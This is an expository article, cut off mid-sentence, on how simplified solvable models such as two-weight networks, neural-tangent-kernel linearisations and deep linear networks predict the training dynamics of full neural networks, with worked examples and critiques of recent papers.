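# When simplified, solvable models predict how full neural networks train

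## Reduced models and what counts as a faithful prediction

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the function fits a set of examples. During training, the error can stay almost level for a long stretch, drop quickly, and level off again. Researchers can record every weight at every step, but a large network has billions of weights, and the movement of each depends on the others. They therefore often turn to a reduced model, a simplified network, dataset or training rule that lets them solve the course of training outright or describe it with a few equations. They treat the solution as a prediction about the full network, which keeps its original nonlinearities, components, data and optimiser.

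In the 2025 lecture slides *Models of representation learning dynamics*, Saxe sees little hope of a complete theory for arbitrary nonlinear networks, but thinks a simpler model that keeps the key features of the problem can give unambiguous predictions and separate the effect of depth from that of the data. The difficulty is knowing which features are key. A prediction from the simpler model can fail in the full network, or hold there for an unrelated reason.

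### Training, saddles and plateaus

Most networks consist of layers. A layer multiplies the numbers coming into it by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through an activation function, for instance ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A loss function scores the output against the desired output, often by squaring the difference. Gradient descent, the basic training rule, computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight (the gradient) and moves all the weights a small distance downhill:

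θ(next) = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights together, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. As η shrinks towards zero, the steps merge into a continuous path and the rule becomes a differential equation, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), called gradient flow. Most of the theory uses gradient flow because differential equations are easier to solve than long chains of discrete steps. Practitioners draw the initial weights at random, and the typical size of the draws, called the initialisation scale, strongly affects how training proceeds.

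Gradient flow stops where the gradient is zero. Such a point may be a minimum or a saddle, where the loss still decreases in some direction. The smallest network with a saddle multiplies its input by two weights, f(x) = abx. Suppose the target is sx, with s > 0. At a = b = 0 the output is zero, and changing either weight alone leaves it at zero because the other weight is still zero. The gradient is therefore zero, even though increasing both weights together would reduce the loss. A network with a single weight, f(x) = wx, has no saddle. Saxe's slides plot the error for chains of one to five weights, and a saddle appears in every chain with two or more.

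Training seldom lands exactly on a saddle, but it can pass close to one, where the slopes are shallow, the weights change slowly, and the loss curve plateaus. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study deep ReLU networks that start with small weights, so that the saddle at the origin dominates early training. Some networks then pass near a series of saddles, with a plateau at each and a fast drop in loss between them. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show it in linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention-based networks. They also point out that the same architectures can train smoothly, without plateaus, from a different initialisation.

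### Loose and strict phase transitions

Papers on training often call any sudden improvement a phase transition. Physicists use the term more narrowly, for certain changes in a system's equilibrium state as an external control quantity, such as temperature, varies. In a first-order transition the equilibrium state jumps, as when water boils. In a second-order transition it changes continuously but with a kink. A crossover is fast but smooth throughout, so it is not a phase transition in the strict sense.

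With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the two-weight network is enough to produce a kink. The quantity to minimise becomes ½(ab − s)² + ½γ(a² + b²), where γ sets the strength of the penalty. For a given product w = ab, the penalty is smallest when the two weights have equal size, and it then equals γ|w|. The best w is therefore zero when γ exceeds s, and it equals s − γ when γ is smaller. As γ falls below s, the best w rises linearly from zero, so the transition is second-order.

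With three weights in the chain, the smallest penalty is (3/2)γ|w|^(2/3), whose graph is infinitely steep at zero, so zero remains a local minimum at any positive γ. As γ falls, a separate minimum forms away from zero and deepens. When it becomes the lower of the two, the best solution jumps to it from zero. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proves more generally that the competition between prediction error and model complexity gives second-order transitions in networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and first-order transitions in networks with more.

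That calculation assumes training finds the exact minimum. With noise in the training rule, the weights keep fluctuating, and a true jump also requires a large system. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) explain why in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. They summarise the network by one number Φ, an order parameter, such as the overlap between a neuron's weights and the target direction. The probability of a given Φ behaves like exp(−d·S(Φ)), where d grows with the size of the system. At large d, nearly all the probability is concentrated at the lowest minimum of S, so the average of Φ can jump when a different minimum becomes the lowest, whereas at small d the average changes more gradually.

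*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that shows all three kinds of change. The network has a single layer of attention, the transformer component that sets how much each position in a sequence draws on every other. Its task is to copy the preceding token, and the control quantity is the amount of training data. With the usual softmax, which turns attention scores into shares that add up to one, the favoured attention pattern jumps to copying at about 300 training examples. Without the softmax, the network first goes through a second-order transition to attending everywhere equally, and then a crossover to copying.

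None of this involves training time. The theory in that paper concerns which attention pattern the data favour, regardless of whether an optimiser reaches it. Lavie and colleagues add that even an exact formula for how long each stage of training lasts is not enough to distinguish a phase transition from a crossover. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) relays a more general reservation, that deep learning runs far from thermodynamic equilibrium, so "phase transition" is at best a metaphor for a qualitative change in how training proceeds. A fast drop in the loss curve alone usually supports only this looser use of the term.

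### What researchers leave out

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a deep learning system into architecture, data, task and learning rule. Theorists have simplified all four, most commonly in the following ways.

One is to fix the features. The theorist replaces the network by the straight-line approximation to it around its starting weights θ₀:

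f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The linearised network is still a complicated function of the input x, but it is linear in the weights, so training it on squared loss is linear regression. In some networks, the weights move so little that the approximation stays good throughout training. These networks are in the lazy regime. In the rich regime, the hidden features change substantially, which a linearised network cannot describe. Simon and colleagues note that linearisation often leads to overestimates of how much data a network needs.

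Dropping the activation functions makes almost the opposite trade-off. A deep linear network, f(x) = W_L···W₂W₁x, is linear in its input and can represent only what a single matrix can. But it is not linear in its weights, because they multiply one another, and its training loss shows plateaus and sudden drops. Linearity in the input is easy to confuse with linearity in the weights, but the two lead to very different predictions.

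Theorists also drop whole components. A transformer normally alternates attention with small multilayer networks (MLPs), but many analyses keep only the attention, or remove its softmax. Lavie and colleagues' model has one layer with one attention head, and merges two of the head's weight matrices into one.

Real data have no simple formula, so another approach is to replace them with random Gaussian inputs, often labelled by a second, fixed network called the teacher. ICLR Blogposts' *A primer on analytical learning dynamics of nonlinear neural networks* works through the classic case, which Saad and Solla solved in the 1990s. They tracked the overlaps between the trained network's neurons and the teacher's, and among the trained neurons themselves, rather than individual weights. With K trained neurons and M teacher neurons, there are KM + K² quantities to track, regardless of the input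 dimension. The equations become exact as the input dimension goes to infinity.

The optimiser is the last part that can be simplified. Gradient flow has no step size, and theorists often also assume unlimited data, which removes the noise from training on small batches.

Most papers combine several of these moves, which makes failures hard to trace. In a February 2026 blog post, *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Liu recommends moving from the simple setting to the real one by changing one feature at a time. If the behaviour changes along the way, the researcher knows which feature to look at.

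### Grades of faithfulness

A prediction of a reduced model is faithful when it holds in the full network for the reason the reduced model gives. The second half of that definition is the hard one to check. Liu records a common complaint about toy models, that a result which carries over may do so "for entirely different reasons". No single experiment rules this out, but some forms of agreement are much harder to get by accident than others. From weak to strong:

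1. The phenomenon also occurs in the full network.
2. Its stages come in the predicted order.
3. Their durations scale as predicted when, say, the initialisation changes.
4. The curve matches in numbers.
5. An intervention has the effect on the full network that the reduced model predicts.

A simplified model can reproduce a phenomenon without reproducing its cause. For example, the two-layer linear networks of Zhang and colleagues and linear attention both have staircase-shaped loss curves, but their plateaus have different causes. In the two-layer networks, the statistics of the data make the weights grow faster in some directions than in others, while in linear attention, some units start out ahead of others. Liu describes a student who saw an odd behaviour in an image-generating model and reproduced it with two-dimensional data and a tiny network. It was unclear whether the mechanism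 was the same, and the measurement that worked in the small setting did not transfer to the original model.

Agreement about the order of training stages is somewhat better evidence. Lavie and colleagues' theory predicts that attention starts out ineffective, then spreads evenly over the context, then settles on the one relevant position. Earlier experiments with two-layer transformers had found matching stages, in which the networks used no context at first, then the frequencies of single tokens, then those of pairs. But this sequence runs from simple to complex, and many other theories would have predicted the same.

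A scaling law is harder to guess. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) asked how long the first plateau lasts when the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at ordinary size. The time grows like log(1/ε) when r = 2 and like ε^−(r−2) when r is three or more. Deep linear networks that start uniformly small obey laws of the same form, with the total depth in place of r. The form of the law therefore still holds with smooth activation functions, but the time depends on the number of small layers rather than the total depth, which a purely linear analysis of uniformly small networks would not have shown. The law requires the target to have some direct correlation with the input. It also does not describe a separate plateau for each feature of the target, since with a single output the features all grow together and the network leaves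 the saddle once.

How much a numerical match shows depends largely on how many of the numbers the theorist fitted beforehand. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) present a favourable case in *Position*. Their full network is a two-layer ReLU network that learns many parity tasks at once (deciding whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of ones), some of which appear far more often than others. Their reduced model gives each task its own pair of weights. They calibrated it on the first task only, and its curves then followed the full network on the other tasks too, as training time, data or network size increased. However, the reduced model has the right feature for every task built in, while the ReLU network has to learn these features.

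Interventions are the hardest test of a reduced model, because a model that matches a training curve by luck gives no reason to expect that a particular change will work. Nam and colleagues discuss grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but performs well on new ones only much later. Their linear analysis attributes the delay to a lazy start, with initial weights that are too large relative to the target. If so, shrinking the network's output should remove the delay. Kumar and colleagues had tried this in 2024 on a small network classifying handwritten digits and on a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, and the delay disappeared in both. This is good evidence that the lazy start matters, but it would equally support a rival theory that predicts the same change will work.

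### A worked example with two weights

The network f(x) = abx is small enough to examine by hand. Here it takes the place of the full network, and the reduced model is its linearisation in the weights. With loss ½(ab − s)², gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

Write w = ab for the quantity that has to reach s. The product rule gives

dw/dt = (a² + b²)(s − w).

The remaining gap s − w closes at the rate a² + b², which changes as the network's weights change. The linearised model fixes this rate at its starting value, which is the neural tangent kernel of this tiny network. How accurately the linearised model predicts training therefore depends on how much the rate changes.

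Start with a = b. The weights then stay equal, a² + b² is the same as 2w, and the equation becomes dw/dt = 2w(s − w). Growth is slow while w is small, fast in the middle, and slow again near the target. The solution is the logistic curve

w(t) = s / (1 + (s/w₀ − 1)e^(−2st)),

where w₀ is the starting value. For s = 1 and a = b = 0.01, the network and its linearisation go as follows.

| Time t | w in the network | Loss in the network | w in the linearised model |
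|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.462 | 0.0007 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 0.297 | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.049 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 0.942 | 0.002 | 0.0013 |

The network reaches w = ½ at t ≈ 4.6. The linearised model, whose rate is fixed at 0.0002, gets there at t ≈ 3,465. Its curve also has the wrong shape, because it climbs fastest at the start and then slows, with no plateau before the rise. It fails even the weakest of the five tests, and it also gets the scaling wrong. When both starting weights are ten times smaller, the network takes only 2.3 more units of time to reach ½, while the linearised model takes a hundred times as long as before. The network's rise from 10% to 90% of the target takes about 2.2 units in either case. Plotted over the whole run, the rise looks more like a step as the initialisation shrinks, but it is smooth at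 every initialisation above zero.

Linearising the equations of motion near the saddle does work here. The product ab is negligible next to s there, so the equations reduce to da/dt = sb and db/dt = sa, and w grows as w₀e^(2st). This puts the halfway point at t ≈ 4.3, close to the true 4.6. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) applies the same idea to attention trained from a small initialisation ε, where the approximation holds for a time of order log(1/ε), after which the weights have grown too large. This approach preserves the way each weight speeds up the other's growth, an effect that linearising the output in the weights removes.

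Now start from a = 10 and b = 0, again with s = 1. The output is again practically zero, so judged by its outputs the network is in nearly the same state as before. To see what happens to the rate, note that a·da/dt and b·db/dt are equal, which means that a² − b² never changes. Call it δ. A little algebra then gives

a² + b² = √(δ² + 4w²).

With δ = 100, the rate rises only from 100 to about 100.02 as w goes from 0 to 1, so the linearised model is almost exact. The network reaches ½ at t ≈ 0.007, with no plateau, and a ends at about 10.0005, so nearly all the change is in b. From the balanced start, where δ was zero, the rate rose ten-thousandfold, from 0.0002 to 2. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0 gives an intermediate case. The rate rises from 1 to 2.24, and the linearised model reaches ½ at 0.69 while the network reaches it at 0.60, so the prediction is inaccurate but still has some use.

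*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) derives the same square root for a neuron with many inputs and solves its training exactly. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) does something similar for larger linear networks, where the curve is sigmoidal when the layers are balanced and approaches an exponential when they are very unequal. The conserved difference between layers also helps explain why Rawal and DeWeese's scaling law carries over. With smooth activation functions, this difference is no longer exactly constant, but it drifts very little while the network is still close to the saddle.

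So the same reduction, applied to the same network and task, is off by a factor of about 750 from one starting point and by a few hundredths of a percent from another. The rule that links this difference to the imbalance δ comes from linear networks, and it changes when ReLU is restored. In linear networks, Kunin and colleagues found rapid feature learning only from balanced starts. In ReLU networks, large output weights combined with small first-layer weights let the first layer change direction very quickly, which alters the set of inputs that each neuron responds to. The features change fast even though the weights hardly move, and this happens from the kind of start that would count as lazy in a linear network. In their experiments, starts that favoured learning in the early layers also shortened the time to grokking in modular arithmetic.

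## Linearised networks and the neural tangent kernel

In the network with two weights, the accuracy of the linearised model depended on how much a single rate changed during training. In a network with millions of weights, a matrix takes the place of that rate. By 2019, theorists had shown that this matrix hardly changes in very wide networks scaled in the usual way. For a time, many thought the linearised model described wide networks in general. Researchers have since compared it directly with full networks, often using the same data and starting weights.

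### From a Taylor expansion to kernel regression

The linearised network is the first-order Taylor expansion of the full network around its starting weights θ₀. Its gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one entry for every weight and does not change during training. The entries act as features, and training changes only how much each feature contributes to the output.

Suppose there are n training examples and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Gradient flow then gives

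dθ/dt = −Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)∇f(xⱼ),

and by the chain rule the output at any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. When K(x, x′) is large, correcting an error at x′ also changes the output at x a lot. The equation is also exact for the full network, but there K changes as the weights change. In the linearised network, K keeps its starting value, which makes the equation solvable.

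Collect the n training errors in a vector r, and the kernel values between training inputs in an n × n matrix, also called K. Then dr/dt = −Kr. Since the matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, the error splits into n independent components, the eigenmodes, and each decays at its own rate:

r_k(t) = r_k(0)e^(−λ_k t).

The network learns the modes with large eigenvalues λ_k first. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, also give the output at a new input, which in the notation used here is

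f_t(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X)K⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt))(y − f₀(X)).

Here X is the set of training inputs, y their labels and f₀ the network's output before training. After long training the exponential vanishes and the formula becomes kernel regression, an older method that predicts the output for a new input by combining the training labels according to how similar their inputs are to the new input, as measured by the kernel. So we can calculate the whole course of training from the starting outputs and gradients, without running it.

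Training does not completely remove the effect of the starting output f₀ on predictions at new inputs, so networks with different random initialisations end with different predictions. At infinite width these predictions follow a Gaussian distribution, and Lee and colleagues derive its mean and covariance at every time during training.

### Why there is no saddle plateau

The squared loss of a linearised network is a convex, bowl-shaped function of the weights. Wherever its gradient is zero, the loss is already as low as it can go, so there are no saddles for training to pass. The solution shows the same thing in the loss curve:

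L(t) = ½Σ r_k(0)²e^(−2λ_k t).

Every term falls fastest at the start, so the sum does too. The same is true of other convex losses, such as the cross-entropy loss common in classification. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, and on a convex surface that length never grows along the path, so the loss curve never steepens. Near a saddle, the gradient starts small and grows as the weights move away, so the loss falls faster over time. If a full network's training loss starts to fall faster while the steps are small, its linearisation around the initial weights cannot explain that run.

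The choice of time axis can hide this difference, so a plateau in the loss on a logarithmic time axis is not evidence of a saddle. Suppose two modes have equal starting errors, eigenvalues of 1 and 0.001, and a total loss of 1. The loss is 0.498 at t = 3, 0.471 at t = 30, 0.274 at t = 300 and 0.001 at t = 3,000. This looks like a plateau between two drops on a logarithmic axis, but like a quick fall with a long tail on a linear one. A jump in accuracy is not evidence of a saddle either. Accuracy can jump in a linearised network because it depends only on which side of a threshold each output is on, and many outputs may cross at about the same time.

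### What makes training lazy

The linearised model stays accurate if the loss can fall a long way before the gradient features change much. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, turned this into a condition on the starting weights. For squared loss, training is lazy when

κ = (distance of the output from the target) × |∇²f| / |∇f|²

is much smaller than one. Here |∇f| is the size of the output's slope in the weights and |∇²f| the size of its curvature. In the two-weight example κ is about 5,000 at the small balanced start, 1 at the intermediate start and 0.01 at the very unequal one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some runs with a large κ may be lazy too.

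Multiplying the output by a large constant α makes almost any smooth model lazy, provided the output starts near zero. Slope and curvature both grow by the factor α, so κ shrinks like 1/α. The weights need to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change in output. The squared term that the linearisation neglects then has size α × (1/α)² = 1/α, which becomes negligible as α grows. One way to make the output start at zero is to subtract the output of an identically initialised copy of the network and train both copies.

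Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that changes only α. A network of 200 ReLU neurons learns from a teacher with three neurons. At α = 0.1, its weight vectors grow and cluster around the teacher's three directions. At α = 30, they barely move, although the loss still drops. Chizat and colleagues also varied the size of the initial weights. The training loss came close to zero whether the weights started small or large, but in 100 dimensions, performance on new data worsened as their initial size increased, until it matched that of the linearised model.

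Width affects training through the same scale. In a two-layer network with m neurons, the usual initialisation in effect multiplies each neuron's contribution by 1/√m. If training shifts every contribution by δ in a useful direction before this scaling, the output changes by m × δ/√m = δ√m. Changing the output by about 1 therefore requires a δ of only about 1/√m, and in the limit of infinite width no single neuron moves noticeably. With a factor of 1/m instead, the output changes by δ, so the neurons have to move just as far in a wide network as in a narrow one.

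Infinite width can therefore lead to either regime. For smooth two-layer models with a general factor α(m), Chizat and colleagues prove that training becomes lazy if mα(m) grows without bound. When α(m) = 1/m, this product stays at 1, and the network instead approaches the mean-field limit, in which a partial differential equation describes how the whole population of neurons moves. Similar rich limits exist for deeper networks, as Simon and colleagues explain, and the maximal update parametrisation is the best-known way to reach them.

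Lee and colleagues seem to disagree with this. They stress that the linear behaviour appears under both the standard parametrisation and the one common in NTK theory, and conclude that width causes it, whatever the parametrisation. But by their own account, the two parametrisations differ only in learning rates that depend on width. Both start with the factor 1/√m, so comparing them does not test the 1/m alternative. Their theorem also requires a learning rate below a threshold and a sufficiently wide network. Under these conditions, the distance between the full and the linearised training paths shrinks at least as fast as 1/√width.

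### Tests at ordinary widths

Theorems about infinite width do not give the width at which a finite network becomes approximately linear. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for about 131,000 steps, and measured how much the weights and the kernel changed. The relative change in the weights shrank like 1/√width in the first and last layers and like 1/width in the middle layers. The kernel's change also shrank roughly like 1/width, which is faster than the theory guarantees. This is fairly strong evidence because the experiment tests the reason for the linear behaviour as well as the outcome. They also report excellent agreement between the predictions of full and linearised networks of practical size, including a wide residual network, an image classifier whose layers have shortcut connections around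 them. But small weight changes are enough to fit 128 images, so the kernel was measured in a favourable case.

In narrower networks, some of the agreement may last only for the start of training. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, studied this stage with an even simpler model, linear in its inputs as well as its weights. They used a two-layer network of width 256 with a smooth activation function, and 20,000 random 50-dimensional Gaussian inputs labelled by a small teacher network. For the first 1,000 steps, the losses of the network and the linear model were indistinguishable, and their outputs on individual test examples agreed closely. The linear model then reached its optimum, while the network kept improving.

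The explanation is that random inputs in high dimensions have almost equal lengths and are almost perpendicular to one another. The kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the inputs' lengths and inner products, so for these inputs, expanding it in powers of the inner product leaves mostly constant and linear terms. Networks can therefore begin by learning a nearly linear function even though their activation functions are nonlinear. When only the first layer trains, the proof requires a width just above the input dimension d, of order d^(1+a) for some small a. The proof also allows the network to leave the lazy regime later. In the experiments, the mismatch shrank as d increased, as predicted.

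Real images do not satisfy the proof's assumptions, but Hu and colleagues found a similar result with photographs of cats and horses from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. They trained a fully connected and a convolutional network, each with four hidden layers, on 10,000 images reduced to 8 × 8 pixels. The networks' test losses again matched the linear model's for about 1,000 steps. After that, both networks began to reduce the part of the error that no linear function of the pixels could remove. The linear model therefore predicted early training well, although shrinking the images made a match more likely. For targets that depend on the length of the input vector, Hu and colleagues had to add a length feature to the linear model.

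In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) asked when a network can be linearised without losing accuracy. They trained ResNet20, a residual network with 20 layers, on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. At various points they froze the gradient features and continued training the linearised model. Freezing the features after three or four epochs (passes through the data) gave at most a third of the error from freezing them at the start. Freezing them after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave about the same accuracy as training the full network to the end. The comparison favoured the linearised models, because Fort and colleagues stopped training them at the point of lowest test error.

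The theory assumes small steps, but large learning rates alone cannot explain the early gap at this width. Fort and colleagues also continued training the full network at the lowest rate that still converged within 1,000 epochs. It still outperformed the linearised network when the switch to this lower rate came in the first few epochs, but not when it came later. The kernel also changed fastest in those first few epochs, then kept changing at a slower, roughly constant speed, even in runs where the learning rate never dropped.

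Linearising later in training works because the full network has learned the features by then. The linearised model can describe the rest of training, but it does not predict how those features arose, and it still cannot produce a later plateau caused by a saddle.

### When the linearised model does better

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, found tasks where the linearised model outperforms the full network, which would not happen if training only ever improved the kernel. They kept the CIFAR-10 images but replaced the labels with the signs of the starting kernel's eigenfunctions, which are its eigenmodes written as functions of the input. They then trained several networks of different sizes, and their linearised versions, on these labels.

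Both the linearised models and the full networks did worse as the eigenvalue became smaller, so the theory's ranking of the tasks by difficulty was correct. The full networks also took longer to fit the harder tasks, and their weights moved further from their starting values. But the linearised models were clearly more accurate, partly because the labels came from their own kernel. The order of difficulty is better evidence for the theory, because generating the labels this way did not guarantee the same order for the full networks.

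In a second set of tasks, the labels depended on which side of a plane the input lay, and the planes ranged from well aligned to poorly aligned with the starting kernel. Convolutional networks again learned the well-aligned tasks more easily but, unlike in the first set, they had a strong advantage over their linearised versions. Alignment with the kernel could be used to rank tasks within each set, but not to predict which kind of model would do better.

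Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues traced the differences to changes in the kernel, which during training aligns much more with the function the network is learning than with other functions. To isolate the effect, they trained an 18-layer residual network on the 400th eigenfunction and linearised it at both its starting and final weights. The model with the final kernel fitted the training labels much faster than the one with the starting kernel, but it was less accurate on new images, with a test accuracy close to that of the full network. The two linearised models differed only in their kernels, so the change in kernel explains both the faster fitting and the poorer generalisation.

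On a more ordinary task, separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, the change in kernel improved accuracy for some networks. These networks outperformed the linearised models mostly when the training set was large. With little data, the networks could fit the examples without their weights changing much, so the linearised models remained good approximations. A linearised model that closely matches a network on a small dataset may therefore match it less well on a larger one.

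### How the model misled

The theorems about lazy networks were correct, but it was a mistake to treat one way of taking the infinite-width limit as a description of wide networks in general. In that limit, the hidden activations for a given input do not change during training, so the network learns no features. Simon and colleagues conclude from this that it is probably the wrong infinite-width limit to study. Chizat and colleagues had earlier seen practical convolutional networks lose accuracy as they were pushed into the lazy regime, until they did no better than some classical linear methods. They thought lazy training was unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks.

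The model also overestimated how much data networks need. If a target depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input, a network in the rich regime can find those directions and concentrate on them. A fixed kernel can use only the features it started with. Vyas and colleagues (2022), whom Simon and colleagues cite on this point, found that the errors of networks and kernels scale differently with the amount of data. A different exponent matters more than a constant factor because the ratio between the errors keeps growing as data increases. For example, if one error fell like n^−0.3 and the other like n^−0.2 (hypothetical exponents), a hundredfold increase in data would cut the first to 25% of its former value and the second to 40%.

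The solution is still useful. Theorists can predict a linearised model's average test error on a given target from the kernel and the distribution of inputs. Simon and colleagues also credit the approach with partly explaining why networks tend to learn simple functions, and with reproducing double descent, where test error rises and then falls again as models grow. These are candidate explanations for full networks. Researchers can measure whether the kernel stays nearly fixed in a particular network.

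### Fine-tuning as a nearly linear regime

The best current case for the linearised model is probably fine-tuning, in which a network trained on a large dataset is trained further on a smaller, more specific one. Simon and colleagues cite Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence that language models stay close to the linearised regime during fine-tuning.

The condition on κ suggests why. A pretrained model often starts much closer to the desired output than a random one, which makes κ smaller. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found that their networks' gradients grew during training, which reduces κ too unless the curvature grows even faster. Fine-tuning datasets are also often small. Finally, pretraining has already adapted the kernel to related tasks, so solutions to a similar new task should lie close to the pretrained weights. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues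 use this last argument to predict that linearising a pretrained network will work well on targets like those it has already learned.

If the new task has little in common with the pretraining tasks, the weights may have to move far enough to change the features, which would make the linearised model less accurate. Even when fine-tuning is close to linear, the linearised model does not explain pretraining, which produces the starting kernel. The experiments of Fort and colleagues are consistent with this account, but they used the same images throughout, so they did not test a change of task.

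### Does attention rule out the lazy regime?

A recent result appears to rule out this kind of linear behaviour for language models, which are built on attention. In *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) calculate that a network with a simplified form of attention would need more than 10²⁴ neurons on MNIST, and more than 10²⁹ on CIFAR-10, to bring its kernel close enough to the infinite-width limit.

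Their attention layer replaces a data matrix X with XXᵀX. The inner products between the original inputs form the matrix G = XXᵀ, and those between the transformed inputs form G³. The layer therefore cubes the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest positive eigenvalue. The original condition number is about 1,200 for MNIST and 8,700 for CIFAR-10. The width in their formula grows with the sixth power of this number, which is why the widths are enormous.

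The algebra for G³ is right, but the model is far from a transformer. The rows of X are the training images, so the layer mixes images with one another, whereas attention in a language model mixes the tokens within a text. The layer has no weights and transforms the images once, before training. The transformed images are then used to train the first layer of an ordinary two-layer ReLU network, while the second layer stays fixed. Minoza and colleagues show that this network has an NTK limit at infinite width. They extend the argument to attention with weight matrices, but they analyse only how the matrices affect the features at initialisation, not during training.

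The proof also does not justify the word "cannot". It gives an upper bound on the difference between the finite-width kernel and its limit, then derives how wide the network must be for that bound to become small. That width would be sufficient, but a much smaller one might be too, since the actual difference can be far below the bound. The proof also relies on the smallest eigenvalue of G, which is zero when there are more images than pixels, as in both datasets. Minoza and colleagues replace it with the smallest positive eigenvalue, but the inequality they use does not justify this step.

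Their estimates for the network without attention show how loose such bounds can be. One of them includes the square of the condition number and comes to about 10¹² neurons on MNIST. Yet they describe this network as converging normally over widths up to 4,096. Their measurements give the distance between the trained network's predictions and those of the infinite-width kernel:

| Dataset and network | Width 16 | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
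|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, without attention | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| MNIST, with attention | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, without attention | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, with attention | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

The rising distances in the rows with attention depart from the usual pattern, but they are hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the network with attention is still closer to its kernel prediction at width 4,096 than the network without attention, and on MNIST the ordinary network has hardly converged. Minoza and colleagues also trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, while the standard NTK describes plain gradient descent. Some of the distance may come from that mismatch.

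A second measurement supports the opposite conclusion: the angle between the finite-width kernel and its infinite-width limit, each treated as one long list of numbers, shrank as the network with attention grew wider. Minoza and colleagues attribute the remaining gap in predictions to the cubed eigenvalues, but the cubing affects both kernels because both use the transformed images. They also tried ordinary softmax attention in the same set-up, but it gave almost every image the same features, which made the comparison uninformative.

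Their findings on training data are more useful in practice. Several methods for tracing a prediction back to influential training examples assume that the network is close to the kernel regime. After small adversarial changes to the most influential images in ten-class MNIST, 28.9% of those images switched between helpful and harmful in the network with attention, compared with 3.3% in the ordinary network. With two CIFAR-10 classes, the rates were about equal, at 14.0% and 15.5%. Influence scores can evidently be fragile on some datasets, but all the experiments started from random weights, so they don't show how stable the scores are when a pretrained language model is fine-tuned.

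## Deep linear networks and the timing of learning

Unlike networks linearised in their weights, deep linear networks have saddle points in their loss, so their training can plateau. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found starting conditions under which an exact formula describes the whole course of training, including when the network learns each part of its task. Theorists have since worked out how much of this timing still holds in networks with nonlinear activation functions.

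### Splitting a network into modes

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Under gradient flow on squared loss, training depends on the data only through two matrices. C_xx holds the correlations among the inputs, and C_yx those between the inputs and the desired outputs:

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C_yx − W₂W₁C_xx) and dW₂/dt = (C_yx − W₂W₁C_xx)W₁ᵀ.

The movement of each weight depends on many others, so these equations are hard to solve directly. Saxe and colleagues first assume whitened inputs, which means rescaling the inputs so that C_xx is the identity matrix. C_yx then contains everything the network can learn. The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, breaks this matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

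C_yx = Σ_k s_k u_k v_kᵀ.

Each piece, called a mode, links an input pattern v_k to an output pattern u_k, and the singular value s_k measures how strongly the two go together. If the inputs were living things and the outputs their properties, the strongest mode might separate animals from plants, and weaker ones might separate birds from fish.

The next step is to describe the weights by mode. Let a_k be the vector of weights that leads from input pattern k to the hidden neurons, and b_k the vector that leads from the hidden neurons to output pattern k. Then

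da_k/dt = (s_k − a_k·b_k)b_k − Σ_{j≠k}(a_k·b_j)b_j,

and the equation for b_k is the same with a and b swapped. Through the first term, the two vectors reinforce each other until their product reaches s_k. The sum describes competition between modes for the same hidden neurons.

Finally, Saxe and colleagues choose a start without competition. For each mode, a_k and b_k point in the same direction, and the directions of different modes are perpendicular. Every product in the sum is then zero and stays zero, so only the lengths a and b change. They obey the equations of the two-weight network f(x) = abx, so a network with thousands of weights has turned into a set of independent two-weight networks, one for each mode. If a and b start equal, the strength w = ab of each mode follows the logistic curve of that network, and it reaches half its final value at

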